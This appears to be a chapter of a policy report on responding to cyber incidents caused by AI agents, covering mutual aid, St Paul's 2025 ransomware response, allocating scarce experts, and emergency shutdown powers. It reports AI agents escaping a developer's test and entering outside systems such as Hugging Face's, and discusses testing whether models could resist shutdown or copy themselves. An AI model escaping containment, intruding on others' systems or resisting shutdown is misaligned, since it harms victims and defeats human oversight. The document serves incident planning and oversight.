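Unlike a hurricane, a cyber incident usually leaves roads and buildings intact, so responders can reach the victims. But a hurricane strikes one region, and neighbouring states can send help. An AI agent could affect organisations in every state on the same afternoon, and few states would have responders to spare.

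### Seven ways a joint response fails

Katrina, the November outages and the earlier AI incidents suggest seven failures that a joint command should watch for.

| Failure | How it happens | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival commands | Officials who feel ignored start their own response, as Gulf coast officials did after the 2010 oil spill | A victim receives conflicting instructions, or two offices give different victim counts | Give each affected government a representative in the command, and send instructions to victims through one office |
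| Requests nobody can process | Requests arrive by email, by telephone and through politicians, faster than staff can sort them | Victims send the same request twice, or an urgent one has nobody in charge of it | Keep one queue, use a one-page form and approve common kinds of help in advance |
| Loss of communications or AI tools | The incident, or the shutdown meant to end it, disables something the responders use | Messages go unacknowledged, and staff switch to personal accounts | Keep printed contact lists, a backup channel from a different supplier and a second AI model |
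| Wrong attribution | Leaders want a cause before engineers have the evidence | The official explanation changes although no new evidence has arrived | Keep at least two explanations open, publish what investigators have checked and give the logs to an independent engineer |
| Simultaneous incidents | Several commands count on the same few experts | The same names appear in more than one plan | Have one office assign the experts, starting with threats to life |
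| Unrequested helpers | Companies and volunteers start work without telling the command | Victims report unknown scans or contradictory advice | Register helpers, then give each a task or ask them to wait |
| Exhaustion | People keep working because nobody can replace them | Staff miss handovers, repeat small mistakes or join every call | Set fixed shifts, train deputies and drop less urgent work |

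What fails first depends on how the overload begins. In a sudden incident, communications and attribution are likely to fail early, as they did in 2005. In a slow overload, requests pile up first. Industry sources described unanswered requests to CISA months before the November outages, and emails about the agency's leaked cloud keys went unanswered in May. An agency in this state can look normal from the inside, so the command should ask victims how long they waited rather than rely on its own staff's impressions.

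Total capacity can look sufficient even when there are too few experts. Suppose only two of the 20 crews in the earlier example can read an AI agent's transcripts, and one incident in five requires this. At 1.5 incidents a day, 0.3 a day need an expert crew, but the two crews can close only 0.2 a day. Their queue grows by one case every ten days while six of the other 18 crews sit idle. Hiring more general responders would not help. The two expert crews should hand over every task that someone else can do, such as copying disks and interviewing staff, and spend their time on the transcripts.

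Shutting down an AI model could also disable the responders' own tools if they use that model to analyse their logs. At its first meeting, the command should ask which of its tools depend on the AI system it may have to stop. It should also check whether the backup relies on the same cloud company or login service as the original, because both could then fail together.

AI makes unrequested helpers harder to manage too. A security firm might send its own AI agents to check every victim for the flaw without asking. Those agents look much like the attacker's to a victim's monitoring system, and a tired responder could spend a night investigating them. The scans can also be wrong. After the PHP flaws, Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 found that external scans misled teams by making some patched sites look vulnerable and some vulnerable ones look safe. Registered helpers should scan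 only from network addresses that the command has given to the victims. Many unrequested helpers could be valuable, and a government short of responders may need to call on companies, volunteers or other states, but it has to know who they are.

Leaders can use the roster to predict exhaustion. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, more than four people working 40 hours each can cover. A developer that names one incident lead and one deputy can keep the post filled for a few days but not for a month, and a water utility with a single technician cannot fill it even for the first night. On the first day, the command should ask each member who will be doing the job in a week. If a member cannot answer, the command should start looking for a replacement that day.

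## Bringing in outside help

An agency that has run out of people or skills can borrow them from other states, the National Guard, other utilities, private firms or an AI developer. Somebody has to state exactly what is missing, find an official with the legal power to ask for it, choose a source, brief and supervise the people who arrive, and send them home at the right time. St Paul, Minnesota, went through all these steps in three weeks in 2025 after human criminals attacked its systems. A city would need much the same help if an AI agent broke into its systems.

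### St Paul, 2025

On Friday 25 July, security software flagged odd behaviour on a backup server at Saint Paul's water utility. The city hired a private response firm, Moxfive, the next day. On Monday the attackers tried to encrypt the city's servers, and officials shut down the whole network, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (2025). On Tuesday the mayor declared a local emergency and asked the governor, Tim Walz, for the National Guard. Walz agreed the same day in *Emergency Executive Order 25-08* (2025), on the grounds that the attack had "exceeded both internal and commercial response capabilities".

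The Guard's cyber team arrived within a few hours of the request. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025) reports that the city had warned the team a day or two earlier that it might need help. Guard members had also trained regularly with the state's IT agency and the FBI since 2023. Thirteen members came at first, and 34 served over the 17-day mission. They installed monitoring software on thousands of devices, helped restore dispatch information to the computers in police cars, and helped more than 3,000 employees reset their passwords in an auditorium. Most of these jobs needed many careful people rather than rare expertise. Meanwhile, Moxfive could concentrate on tracing the attackers and planning the recovery.

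Emergency calls and payroll kept running throughout. The city refused to pay a ransom, and the attackers published about 43 gigabytes of its files. Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026) put the unplanned cost at $2.5 million, including more than $2 million for services, and reported that the state had approved $1.2 million in aid. The help seems to have worked, although most of the evidence comes from the city's own account. The city was still finishing its after-action report in March 2026. Walz has since also sent the Guard to Winona County, according to CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack*.

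### Writing a request that somebody can answer

A request to "send cyber experts" is too vague, because the official who receives it has to guess which experts, how many and for how long. The requesting agency can estimate how many it needs from the difference between the number of incidents it opens and the number it closes each day. The table shows a fictional request from a water utility after an AI agent has reached its pump controls.

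| Item | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Help with the AI attack | List every pump setting the agent changed between 1 and 3 March |
| Skill | Cyber experts | On each shift, two people who can read this developer's agent transcripts and one engineer who knows our make of controller |
| Number | As many as possible | Three people a shift, two shifts a day, six people in all |
| Access | Whatever they need | Copies of the logs, and an escort inside the plant; no ability to change settings |
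| Duration | Until it is fixed | 72 hours from 08:00 on Tuesday, with a review after 48 hours |
| Payer | We can settle that later | The state pays wages and travel up to $60,000; the developer pays its own staff |

The access line matters most for safety, because a tired outsider who changes a setting in a working plant could do more damage than the agent did. The skill line saves the most time, because a neighbouring state can see at once which of the needed skills it can supply. It might offer a controller engineer, for example, even if it has nobody who can read the transcripts.

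An agency can start making calls before it finishes this form. St Paul warned the Guard early, which gave it a day or two to get ready without committing the city to anything.

### Who may ask

The engineers who know what is missing usually lack the authority to request it. Requests normally go from town to state to federal government, a process that broke down during Hurricane Katrina. According to FEMA, a town tries its agreements with neighbours before asking the state, and a state can ask other states before asking the federal government. A private hospital would normally start with its local emergency manager.

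States lend each other resources through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC). A state can receive them only after its governor declares an emergency. According to EMAC, only state emergency management agency officials to whom the governor has given financial responsibility can sign the request, and the agreed terms are legally binding. If two people in a state can sign, the plan should list both phone numbers.

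The kinds of help available can also depend on the incident's legal category. EMAC covers every kind of hazard, but the European Union's reserve of private responders covers only cybersecurity incidents, so it might not help a police force that an AI agent had overwhelmed with false reports.

### Choosing a source

EMAC has the widest reach, with 55 members: all 50 states, the District of Columbia and four territories. The two states sign an agreement on the people, the mission and the estimated cost. The requesting state directs the work and reimburses the other state afterwards. States can prepare by describing and costing a team in advance. Requests start with the closest states, and deployments typically last at least 14 days, according to *Supporting Neighboring States with EMAC Mutual Aid Resources Pivotal to Disaster Response*, from California's emergency agency, Cal OES. People who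 read logs can often work remotely, so distance matters much less for them than for fire engines, and in an AI incident a state should ask whoever has the right skill.

The National Guard can be faster, but it has only 23 cyber units nationwide, so many governors would have to borrow one from another state. Members of these units also tend to have civilian jobs in IT. St Paul's chief information security officer belonged to the Minnesota unit and worked for the city throughout the attack. If an AI agent attacked 40 organisations in one state, calling up the Guard could take security staff away from some of the victims. The state should therefore check where unit members work before it counts on all of them.

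Electricity and gas companies have a ten-year-old scheme called Cyber Mutual Assistance. Joining is free. Each member names a coordinator and signs a non-disclosure agreement, and any member that receives emergency help reimburses the helper's costs, according to the American Public Power Association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026). The industry council behind the scheme, the ESCC, has counted more than 190 participants, which serve over 85% of US electricity and gas customers. No member has to help, and a company that fears the same agent will reach its own network next may prefer to keep its experts working on its own defense.

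The EU pays private firms in advance to help with major cyber incidents, through a reserve run by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Under ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, a member state's cyber crisis authority or national response team can ask for help, as can the EU's own institutions and some partner countries. ENISA assesses the requests and can convert unused services into preventive work. The reserve was due to be working by late 2025, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025). Its budget is €36 million ($42 million) over three years. That is $14 million a year for the whole EU, which would pay for fewer than six recoveries as expensive as St Paul's. ENISA also checks who owns and controls each provider, so a US AI developer might have to help through a separate arrangement.

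A commercial responder is the simplest choice for a single victim, because hiring one doesn't require a governor's involvement. Moxfive was at work a day after St Paul detected the attackers. On 20 August it also gave the city a signed statement that the city's email system was safe, which no public helper had provided, and partners such as the county relied on that statement when they reconnected. But a firm with 30 clients cannot serve them all at once, and a victim without a contract will probably wait longest.

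| Source | Speed | Legal basis | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other states, through EMAC | No fixed time; quicker if the helping state has described and costed a team beforehand | State laws, a governor's declaration and a signed agreement | The requesting state | The helping states may face the same incident |
| National Guard cyber team | A few hours in St Paul, after an early warning | A governor's order | The state, in Minnesota's case | 23 units, whose members may work for other victims |
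| Cyber Mutual Assistance | Depends on who volunteers | Membership and a non-disclosure agreement | The company that receives help | Only electricity and gas companies, with no duty to help |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | ENISA advertises no response time | The EU Cyber Solidarity Act | The EU budget | Only major cyber incidents, with a small budget |
| Commercial responder | A day in St Paul | A contract | The victim | Price, and clients who all call at once |

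A city would do well to sign a commercial contract now that sets prices and a maximum response time, and to warn the Guard as soon as an incident looks serious. EMAC suits an incident that will last for weeks.

### Briefing and supervising the helpers

Helpers take up time at first because someone has to tell them what has happened, what their task is, who supervises them, which systems they must not touch and how to avoid destroying evidence. St Paul trained Guard members to check identities and scan devices the day before the mass password reset, and they processed nearly 1,000 employees on the first day. Under EMAC, the requesting state directs the mission while the sending state stays accountable for its own people, so helpers know whom to contact if they object to an order.

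Costa Rica had to manage help from several countries at once after the Conti ransomware gang got into its finance ministry's systems on 11 April 2022. The ministry responsible for technology learned of the breach only on 17 April, when it found the gang's boast on the dark web. The attacks affected 27 government bodies, nine of them severely. *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023) describes how officials called existing contacts. Spain sent a technical team and 100,000 licences for software that blocks ransomware, Israel shared intelligence, the United States gave technical support, and Microsoft and Cisco supplied free tools. Costa Rica already had agreements with Spain and Israel and partnerships with both companies. The government put one technical team in charge of all the help, with members from the relevant agencies, the courts, the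 banks and private industry.

Ukraine had no such single channel in 2022. Its seven cybersecurity agencies faced a task likely to exceed their capacity, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), and the government asked for help early in the war. A group of Western companies formed the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative within weeks of the invasion. *Cyber Defense Assistance and Ukraine* (Rattray and Lee, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the group had helped deliver over $40 million in assistance from 32 companies to 25 Ukrainian organisations. But many Ukrainian organisations approached the same donors, sometimes with conflicting lists of needs. Ukraine and ten Western governments did not formally set up the Tallinn Mechanism, which works from one ranked list, until December 2023.

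Rattray runs the Collaborative, so the paper's criticism of the Collaborative is more convincing than its praise. Recipients often had no time to report what had helped, so it is hard to know how much of the $40 million helped. The same would happen in an AI incident unless the command asked each helper's supervisor to write two lines at the end of every shift, saying what the helper finished and whether the team still needs that person.

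Personal contacts worked faster than official channels in Ukraine. *Ukraine’s Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, draws on responses from 39 people in 21 Ukrainian organisations, who relied mainly on Signal, WhatsApp and people they knew. The centre warns that such coordination can collapse when one person changes jobs. A command should let people find help through people they know, then enter every request in the official queue so that a second contact does not send the same team.

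### Sending the helpers home

The Guard left St Paul on 14 August, once the monitoring software was installed on the city's devices and the mass reset was over. Recovery was far from complete, but the city's technology staff and contractors were able to take over the Guard's remaining tasks.

Costa Rican officials relaxed too early. They thought they had the attack under control by 8 May 2022, the day a new president took office. On 31 May a second gang, Hive, used credentials stolen earlier to attack the social security fund, which runs public health care. Local reports said the attack damaged 10,400 computers and 759 of the fund's 1,500 servers. Jorge Mora Flores, who had directed digital governance at the technology ministry, blamed the change of government and the lack of continuity between response teams. He had worked for the outgoing government, so the new one might give a different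 account. Either way, officials were checking whether the ransomware was still spreading, but they also needed to check whether anyone had replaced every stolen password. By June the government had spent more than $24 million on the response.

Before helpers leave, local staff should have done the job without them for at least one full shift. The helpers should write down what remains unfinished, return or delete the data they hold, and watch someone close their accounts, because an attacker can use a login left open. After an AI incident, the developer should keep monitoring for its agents after its engineers leave.

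Much of the help given to Ukraine had no end date. Companies had planned licences and training as one-off gifts, but recipients needed renewals as the war continued, and new offers had fallen sharply by early 2025. Microsoft's support is an exception. Fortune (2023) valued its first year at $430 million, including 30,000 hours of staff time. In June 2026 the company extended its free cloud services until the end of 2027, bringing the total value of its support above $700 million (Microsoft, 2026).

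### What AI developers could supply

When a developer's own model caused the incident, the command should treat the company's logs and expert staff as something the company is obliged to provide, however it describes them publicly. Developers can also offer help that is available from several companies, such as computing power to search millions of log entries and AI tools that find and fix security flaws.

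Most public offers so far are for tools. After attacks on US water systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free use of its models, with technical help. Michigan received one of these offers in August, according to SamSearch's *OpenAI Provides $1M Cybersecurity Support to Michigan's Water Infrastructure* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The commitment covers subsidised access to OpenAI's security models, training and hands-on support, starting with water systems, power grids, local governments and other organisations short of money. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves thousands of public bodies, will pair the tools with guided training.

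Anthropic has offered state and local governments up to $15 million in credits for its Claude models, with smaller governments eligible for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop. Exame's *E se a IA sair do controle?* (2026) describes a second Anthropic programme, from October, that gives models, engineering support and threat research to companies that protect industrial systems. It makes sense to reach small utilities through suppliers they already use, because much industrial equipment cannot be stopped for repairs and the suppliers know which fixes are safe.

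OpenAI's commitment is more than 20 times the size of the EU reserve, but much of OpenAI's billion is discounted use of its own products, while the reserve pays for incident responders' time. A water utility with one technician cannot do much with credits during an overnight incident and needs someone to help. Developers can provide people when they want to. About six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the National Security Agency in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), which relays anonymous sources. The most useful addition would be a public promise to send a specific number of engineers to a hospital or a state command within a set time, which neither company has made.

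AI models' safety filters can block defenders in the middle of an attack. In October 2026 the coding company OpenCode was attacked for 48 hours and used leading AI models to defend itself until their filters blocked the work, as had happened to Hugging Face in July. OpenCode had earlier applied to an OpenAI programme with looser filters for defenders, and by luck its approval came through during the attack. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by two Yale law students, proposes a government line through which victims could get monitored access to unfiltered models for about 72 hours. CISA could vouch for many of them, since nearly 7,800 infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service. The idea is good, but CISA would need staff to answer the line, and attackers would call it too. Hospitals and utilities should apply to the existing programmes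 now.

In August, over 150 organisations joined OpenAI in an open letter on cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that the letter called on AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The text on OpenAI's website, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks more loosely for "responsible model access", funding and hands-on support, and neither wording obliges a company to respond to a request for help.

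### When the helper caused the harm or has something to sell

On 3 August 2026, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the Hugging Face break-in, accusing the company of "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe. A month later, OpenAI was offering subsidised security tools to state governments nationwide. A state can reasonably accept the tools and continue the investigation, provided it keeps the two separate.

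If the developer's own agent caused the incident, the victim or an independent firm should copy the evidence before the developer's engineers touch anything. The engineers should work on copies wherever possible, with a representative of the victim beside them and every command recorded. The victim should not store its evidence on the developer's computers. The request for help should state that accepting help does not settle fault or compensation. An outside firm, or engineers from a rival developer, should confirm that the agents are gone, much as Moxfive vouched for St Paul's email.

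Companies with products to sell can also do slower harm, by making the places they help dependent on them. Over 85% of the organisations in the NATO CCDCOE survey relied heavily on US technology companies. Technical experts told the centre that, because of choices Ukraine had made in an emergency, changing suppliers would mean rebuilding whole systems. Ukraine's government approved rules against such lock-in only in 2024, two years after the invasion. Ukraine could hardly have refused the help, and many respondents thought Russian missiles were a greater threat to their data than foreign companies were. An American city choosing an AI security tool after an incident has more time than Ukraine did to consider the risk of lock-in.

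That city should accept free tools only if the offer has an end date, does not renew automatically and gives the city the right to export its data in a common format. The company providing the tools should keep its sales staff away and should not use what it learns about the city's systems in a later bid. If the city wants to buy the tools, it should invite competing offers after the emergency is over.

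The supplier can also withdraw. NATO CCDCOE cites Elon Musk's refusal to activate Starlink, a satellite internet service, for a Ukrainian operation against the Russian fleet. Access to AI can also end suddenly. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic suspended two of its strongest models on 12 June 2026 for all of the roughly 200 organisations in a programme for defenders, and said it was working with the US government to restore access. A defender's backup model should therefore come from a different company.

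### Dividing scarce experts between governments

A developer can't send the same engineer to two countries at once, even though it can sell both the same software. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, Ukraine and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among the users of its security models. If one bad agent reached systems in several of those places and in a few US states, all of them would want help from the few people who understand it. Without a rule, the developer would probably send these experts to its biggest customer, the first caller or the government with the most power over it.

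A fairer rule sends experts first wherever somebody could die. It ranks the remaining requests by how much good each day of an expert's time would do:

benefit per expert-day = (people affected × days of disruption avoided) ÷ expert-days needed

An expert-day is one expert working for one day. If two victims rank equally, the one that has waited longer gets help first. Payment, nationality and past business with the developer do not affect a victim's place on the list, but a victim that can hire competent help elsewhere moves down. Every victim still waiting gets a phone call within the hour and written instructions for protecting its systems.

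Suppose a developer has six experts, and four invented requests arrive on the same morning. Country A is the developer's home.

| Request | People affected | Days of disruption avoided | Expert-days needed | Benefit per expert-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group in country B, turning ambulances away | Lives at risk | Not scored | 3 | Goes first |
| Prescription service in country B | 100,000 | 6 | 3 | 200,000 |
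| Benefits office in country A | 300,000 | 4 | 12 | 100,000 |
| Bank in country A, offering triple pay | 50,000 | 1 | 3 | About 17,000 |

On the first day, three experts go to the hospital group and three to the prescription service, and both teams finish that evening. All six then spend two days at the benefits office, and the bank waits until the fourth day unless it hires someone else.

Suppose the benefits office had called first and got the four experts it wanted for three days. The other two would finish at the hospitals at midday on the second day and at the prescription service on the evening of the third. The benefits office would finish on the third evening either way, so Country A loses nothing by waiting a day, and the hospitals get their systems back half a day sooner if it does. This assumes that six people can do in two days what four would do in three, which is realistic for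 searching logs but not for a repair that one person has to do step by step.

The formula treats a day without medicine as equal to a day without a benefit payment, and it gives victims a reason to exaggerate their numbers. It could also leave a small town with a difficult problem waiting forever, so any request that has waited three days should get at least one expert. An official from a government with no request in the queue could check the scores at the start of each shift and reassign experts when the facts change.

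Country A might still order the developer to serve its own agencies first. The developer should therefore ask governments to accept the rule before an incident, when none of them knows which country's hospitals will have to wait for help.

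## Deciding what to do when no authority answers or authorities disagree

A public authority may take too long to answer, as Services Australia did after OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. In other incidents, an official may answer at once but not know what to do, or two officials may want opposite things. The developer then has to decide how much it may do alone. People may get hurt if it waits too long, but if it does too much, it may cut off a hospital or commit a crime.

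### A rule for acting alone

The developer should ask whose system the action would affect, whether the action can be reversed, and who would be harmed by waiting. Pausing its own agents to protect outsiders is the easiest action to justify, because the developer owns the agents and can restart them later, while a delay would harm other people. Deleting the model is harder to justify, even though the developer owns it, because deletion would permanently destroy evidence.

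Whether an action is reversible depends on its effects. An engineer can restore a model in minutes but cannot undo an ambulance delay caused by the dispatchers' software being off.

The question about waiting helps prevent excuses. A developer that claims it had no time to ask should be able to say who would have been hurt while it waited. If waiting would harm only the developer, through lost computing time or bad publicity, the developer should get an answer before doing anything that affects others.

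| Action | Whose system | Can anyone reverse it? | Who bears the harm of waiting | Act without an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause agents in an internal test | The developer's | Yes | Outsiders | Yes, at once |
| Cut a public model's web access | The developer's, but customers rely on it | Mostly | Outsiders | Yes, while calling critical customers |
| Switch off a model that ambulance dispatchers use | The developer's, but patients depend on it | The switch, but not a late ambulance | Patients, whichever choice is wrong | Only if leaving it on endangers lives |
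| Delete the model | The developer's | No | Usually nobody, once the model is off | No; lock it away |
| Remove an agent's program from a victim's server | The victim's | Often not | The victim | Only if the victim agreed beforehand |

### The rule in three invented incidents

Suppose a developer finds its test agents inside a clinic's booking system at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The clinic's phone goes to voicemail, and the national cyber agency doesn't call back. The developer should stop the agents, revoke the credentials it controls, and then call the cloud company that hosts the clinic's server. That company may be able to isolate the machine under its contract with the clinic. The developer should also ask the police to knock on the manager's door. It should not log in to the server to clean up, even if the agents left a way in. It should record the time of every call, because a court may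 later ask how hard it tried.

In another incident, a county emergency manager answers immediately but knows nothing about AI, and the county's dispatchers use the affected model to sort calls. The developer should ask how long the dispatchers can work on paper, which the manager can answer, rather than whether to shut down the model. The developer can then propose a default: "We will cut the model's web access at 14:00 unless you tell us that this would endanger somebody." If the manager doesn't reply, the developer can go ahead with a step that it can undo in a minute, but not with a full shutdown. If the manager understands the problem but lacks the power to act, the developer should ask who has it and stay on the line while the manager calls them.

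In the last incident, agents have left a program on a hospital's pharmacy server. The FBI wants the server to keep running so it can see where the program sends data. The state health department wants it off now. The server belongs to the hospital, so the developer should not decide which agency to follow. It should get both agencies and the hospital on one call and ask each agency whether it is giving an order or making a request, and under what law. Often at least one is only making a request. The hospital might copy the server's memory and disk for the FBI, then move the pharmacy to a clean machine. If there is no time for that, the patients' safety takes priority over the FBI's investigation.

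### Entering other people's systems

A developer may know exactly which file to delete from the clinic's server and still have to stay out of it. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to send a command to deliberately cause unauthorised damage. The act has no general exception for good intentions, and a victim with losses of at least $5,000 can sue. Liability under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on whether the access was authorised.

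Prosecutors may have nobody to charge for the agent's break-in, but an engineer who followed the agent in to repair the damage would have entered intentionally and could be charged. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but this policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a civil suit, and deleting files from a working server may not count as research.

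The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with written consent. It does not cover measures that break into someone else's system or substantially harm it. A 2017 bill would have let victims pursue attackers into other networks, within limits, but it never became law.

Even sending a "stop" command to a program the agent left behind is risky. The FBI got a warrant before it sent such commands in the 2021 Microsoft Exchange operation. A developer can ask the FBI to do the same or seek a civil court order, as Microsoft has done to seize internet domains that criminals used to control hijacked computers. Getting permission in advance is quickest, so contracts with hospitals and utilities should specify what the developer may remove in an emergency.

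Courts excuse some trespasses in emergencies. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept a ship tied to somebody else's dock during a storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. Minnesota's supreme court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. A developer that entered someone else's server without permission in an emergency could make a similar argument, but could not rely on it, because the US Supreme Court has called it an open question whether federal judges can recognise a necessity defence that a criminal statute does not mention.

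### Who can order a shutdown

No US law yet gives an official a power designed for shutting down a dangerous AI model. The experts who want California to shorten its reporting deadline also want to create such a power. Under the plan described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

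Under California's proposal for emergency AI shutdowns, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control before issuing an order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and lift the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Companies would also have to test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and whether outsiders could reach the controls, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

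The main argument for the plan is that a company's own staff may hesitate, as OpenAI's did on 27 June, so someone outside the company should be able to overrule them. A lawful order also helps a developer that wants to stop but fears lawsuits from its customers.

The plan's weakest part is the trigger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that "emergency" is a judgement, and that summaries of the plan do not specify what evidence an official would need. It raises the same objection to the SAFE AI Act, a federal outline from 19 November with its own emergency stop power. A better trigger would be one people can check, such as "the model's agents are active on an outside system, and the developer has not stopped them within an hour of learning about it". Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects companies to challenge it in court over free speech, due process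 and whether California can regulate beyond its borders.

In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The plan would also take time. Wiblin explains that a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

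The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The company would carry out the secretary's order, which could begin with limits on access or computing power. The government would hold no switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Triggers include a model sabotaging a shutdown and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage.

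The bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of an unreleased model. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, by which time an order could be useless.

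In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough, which is fair given the 15 days. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. That concern is less convincing because US developers have no binding shutdown standard today, so even a low one would be an improvement.

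The federal government has already taken models offline without a new law. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners in the US and the company's own foreign staff, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Most customers waited nearly three weeks to get Fable back. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

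In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The company has an obvious interest in that argument, but the order does illustrate the problem, because export controls govern who may use a model and are poorly suited to dealing with what the model does. Anthropic was also suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. The lawsuit made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the order was a safety decision or part of that dispute.

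Officials can also find unexpected uses for broad emergency laws. Presidents usually use the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* cites a Washington Post report that in November Pentagon leaders discussed using the act to press the chipmaker Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive. A Pentagon official denied this, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. A shutdown law should therefore list the permitted reasons for an order and make each order expire.

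The EU has the clearest power already in force. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold talks with the developer first, and some measures depend on an evaluation of the model, so the power is better suited to a dangerous product than to a model escape that lasts a weekend.

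### Models that nobody can recall

None of these powers can retrieve a model people have already downloaded. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California's report acknowledges that models on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Authorities can ask websites to stop distributing such a model and cloud companies to stop running it, but private copies will remain.

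The alternative is to restrict a model before its release. The Trump administration considered limits on downloadable models in July. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that most of the industry opposed the idea in an open letter organised by Nvidia, and that OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

A shutdown law would not cover all AI, as this objection shows, but that is a poor reason to have no such law. In the Medicare, Hugging Face and Philadelphia incidents, the developer ran the model itself and could have stopped it. If downloadable models become able to do what the July agents did, governments will have to rely much more on warning potential victims and fixing their systems.

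### When governments contradict each other

In many conflicts between governments, a developer can comply with both. If California orders it to stop a model and a federal agency allows but does not require the model to keep running, the developer can satisfy both by stopping. It has to choose which authority to obey only when one forbids what another requires.

Suppose California orders a full shutdown while the NSA insists that it needs the same model to defend military networks. A valid federal order overrides a conflicting state one, but a phone call from a federal official does not. The developer should ask each for a written order and the law that authorizes it. Meanwhile, it could switch the model off for the public and ask California to allow one isolated copy for the NSA. If either rejects this arrangement, a court should decide.

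Conflicts between authorities may become more common. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest that states may move faster than Congress after November's elections. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants federal rules that set a minimum and let states go further. That would let a state respond quickly to a danger the federal government ignored, but a developer could also receive several different shutdown orders in one night. States with stricter laws should agree that the first to issue an order takes the lead, unless people in another state face a separate danger.

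Disputes between countries are harder to resolve because no court has authority over both governments. The Trump administration has not published its framework for advanced models, and Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the EU's AI Office demanded access to a model that the US government had closed to foreigners, the developer could not obey both. It should tell the AI Office in writing which US order prevents access, ask the US government for permission to grant it, and hand over whatever logs the order allows.

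The June order could have disrupted an emergency response inside Anthropic too. If agents had escaped that weekend, the company could not have let its foreign engineers use the two models to trace them. Developers should ask the Commerce Department now for a standing exemption for named incident responders.

### Whether companies should have emergency authority

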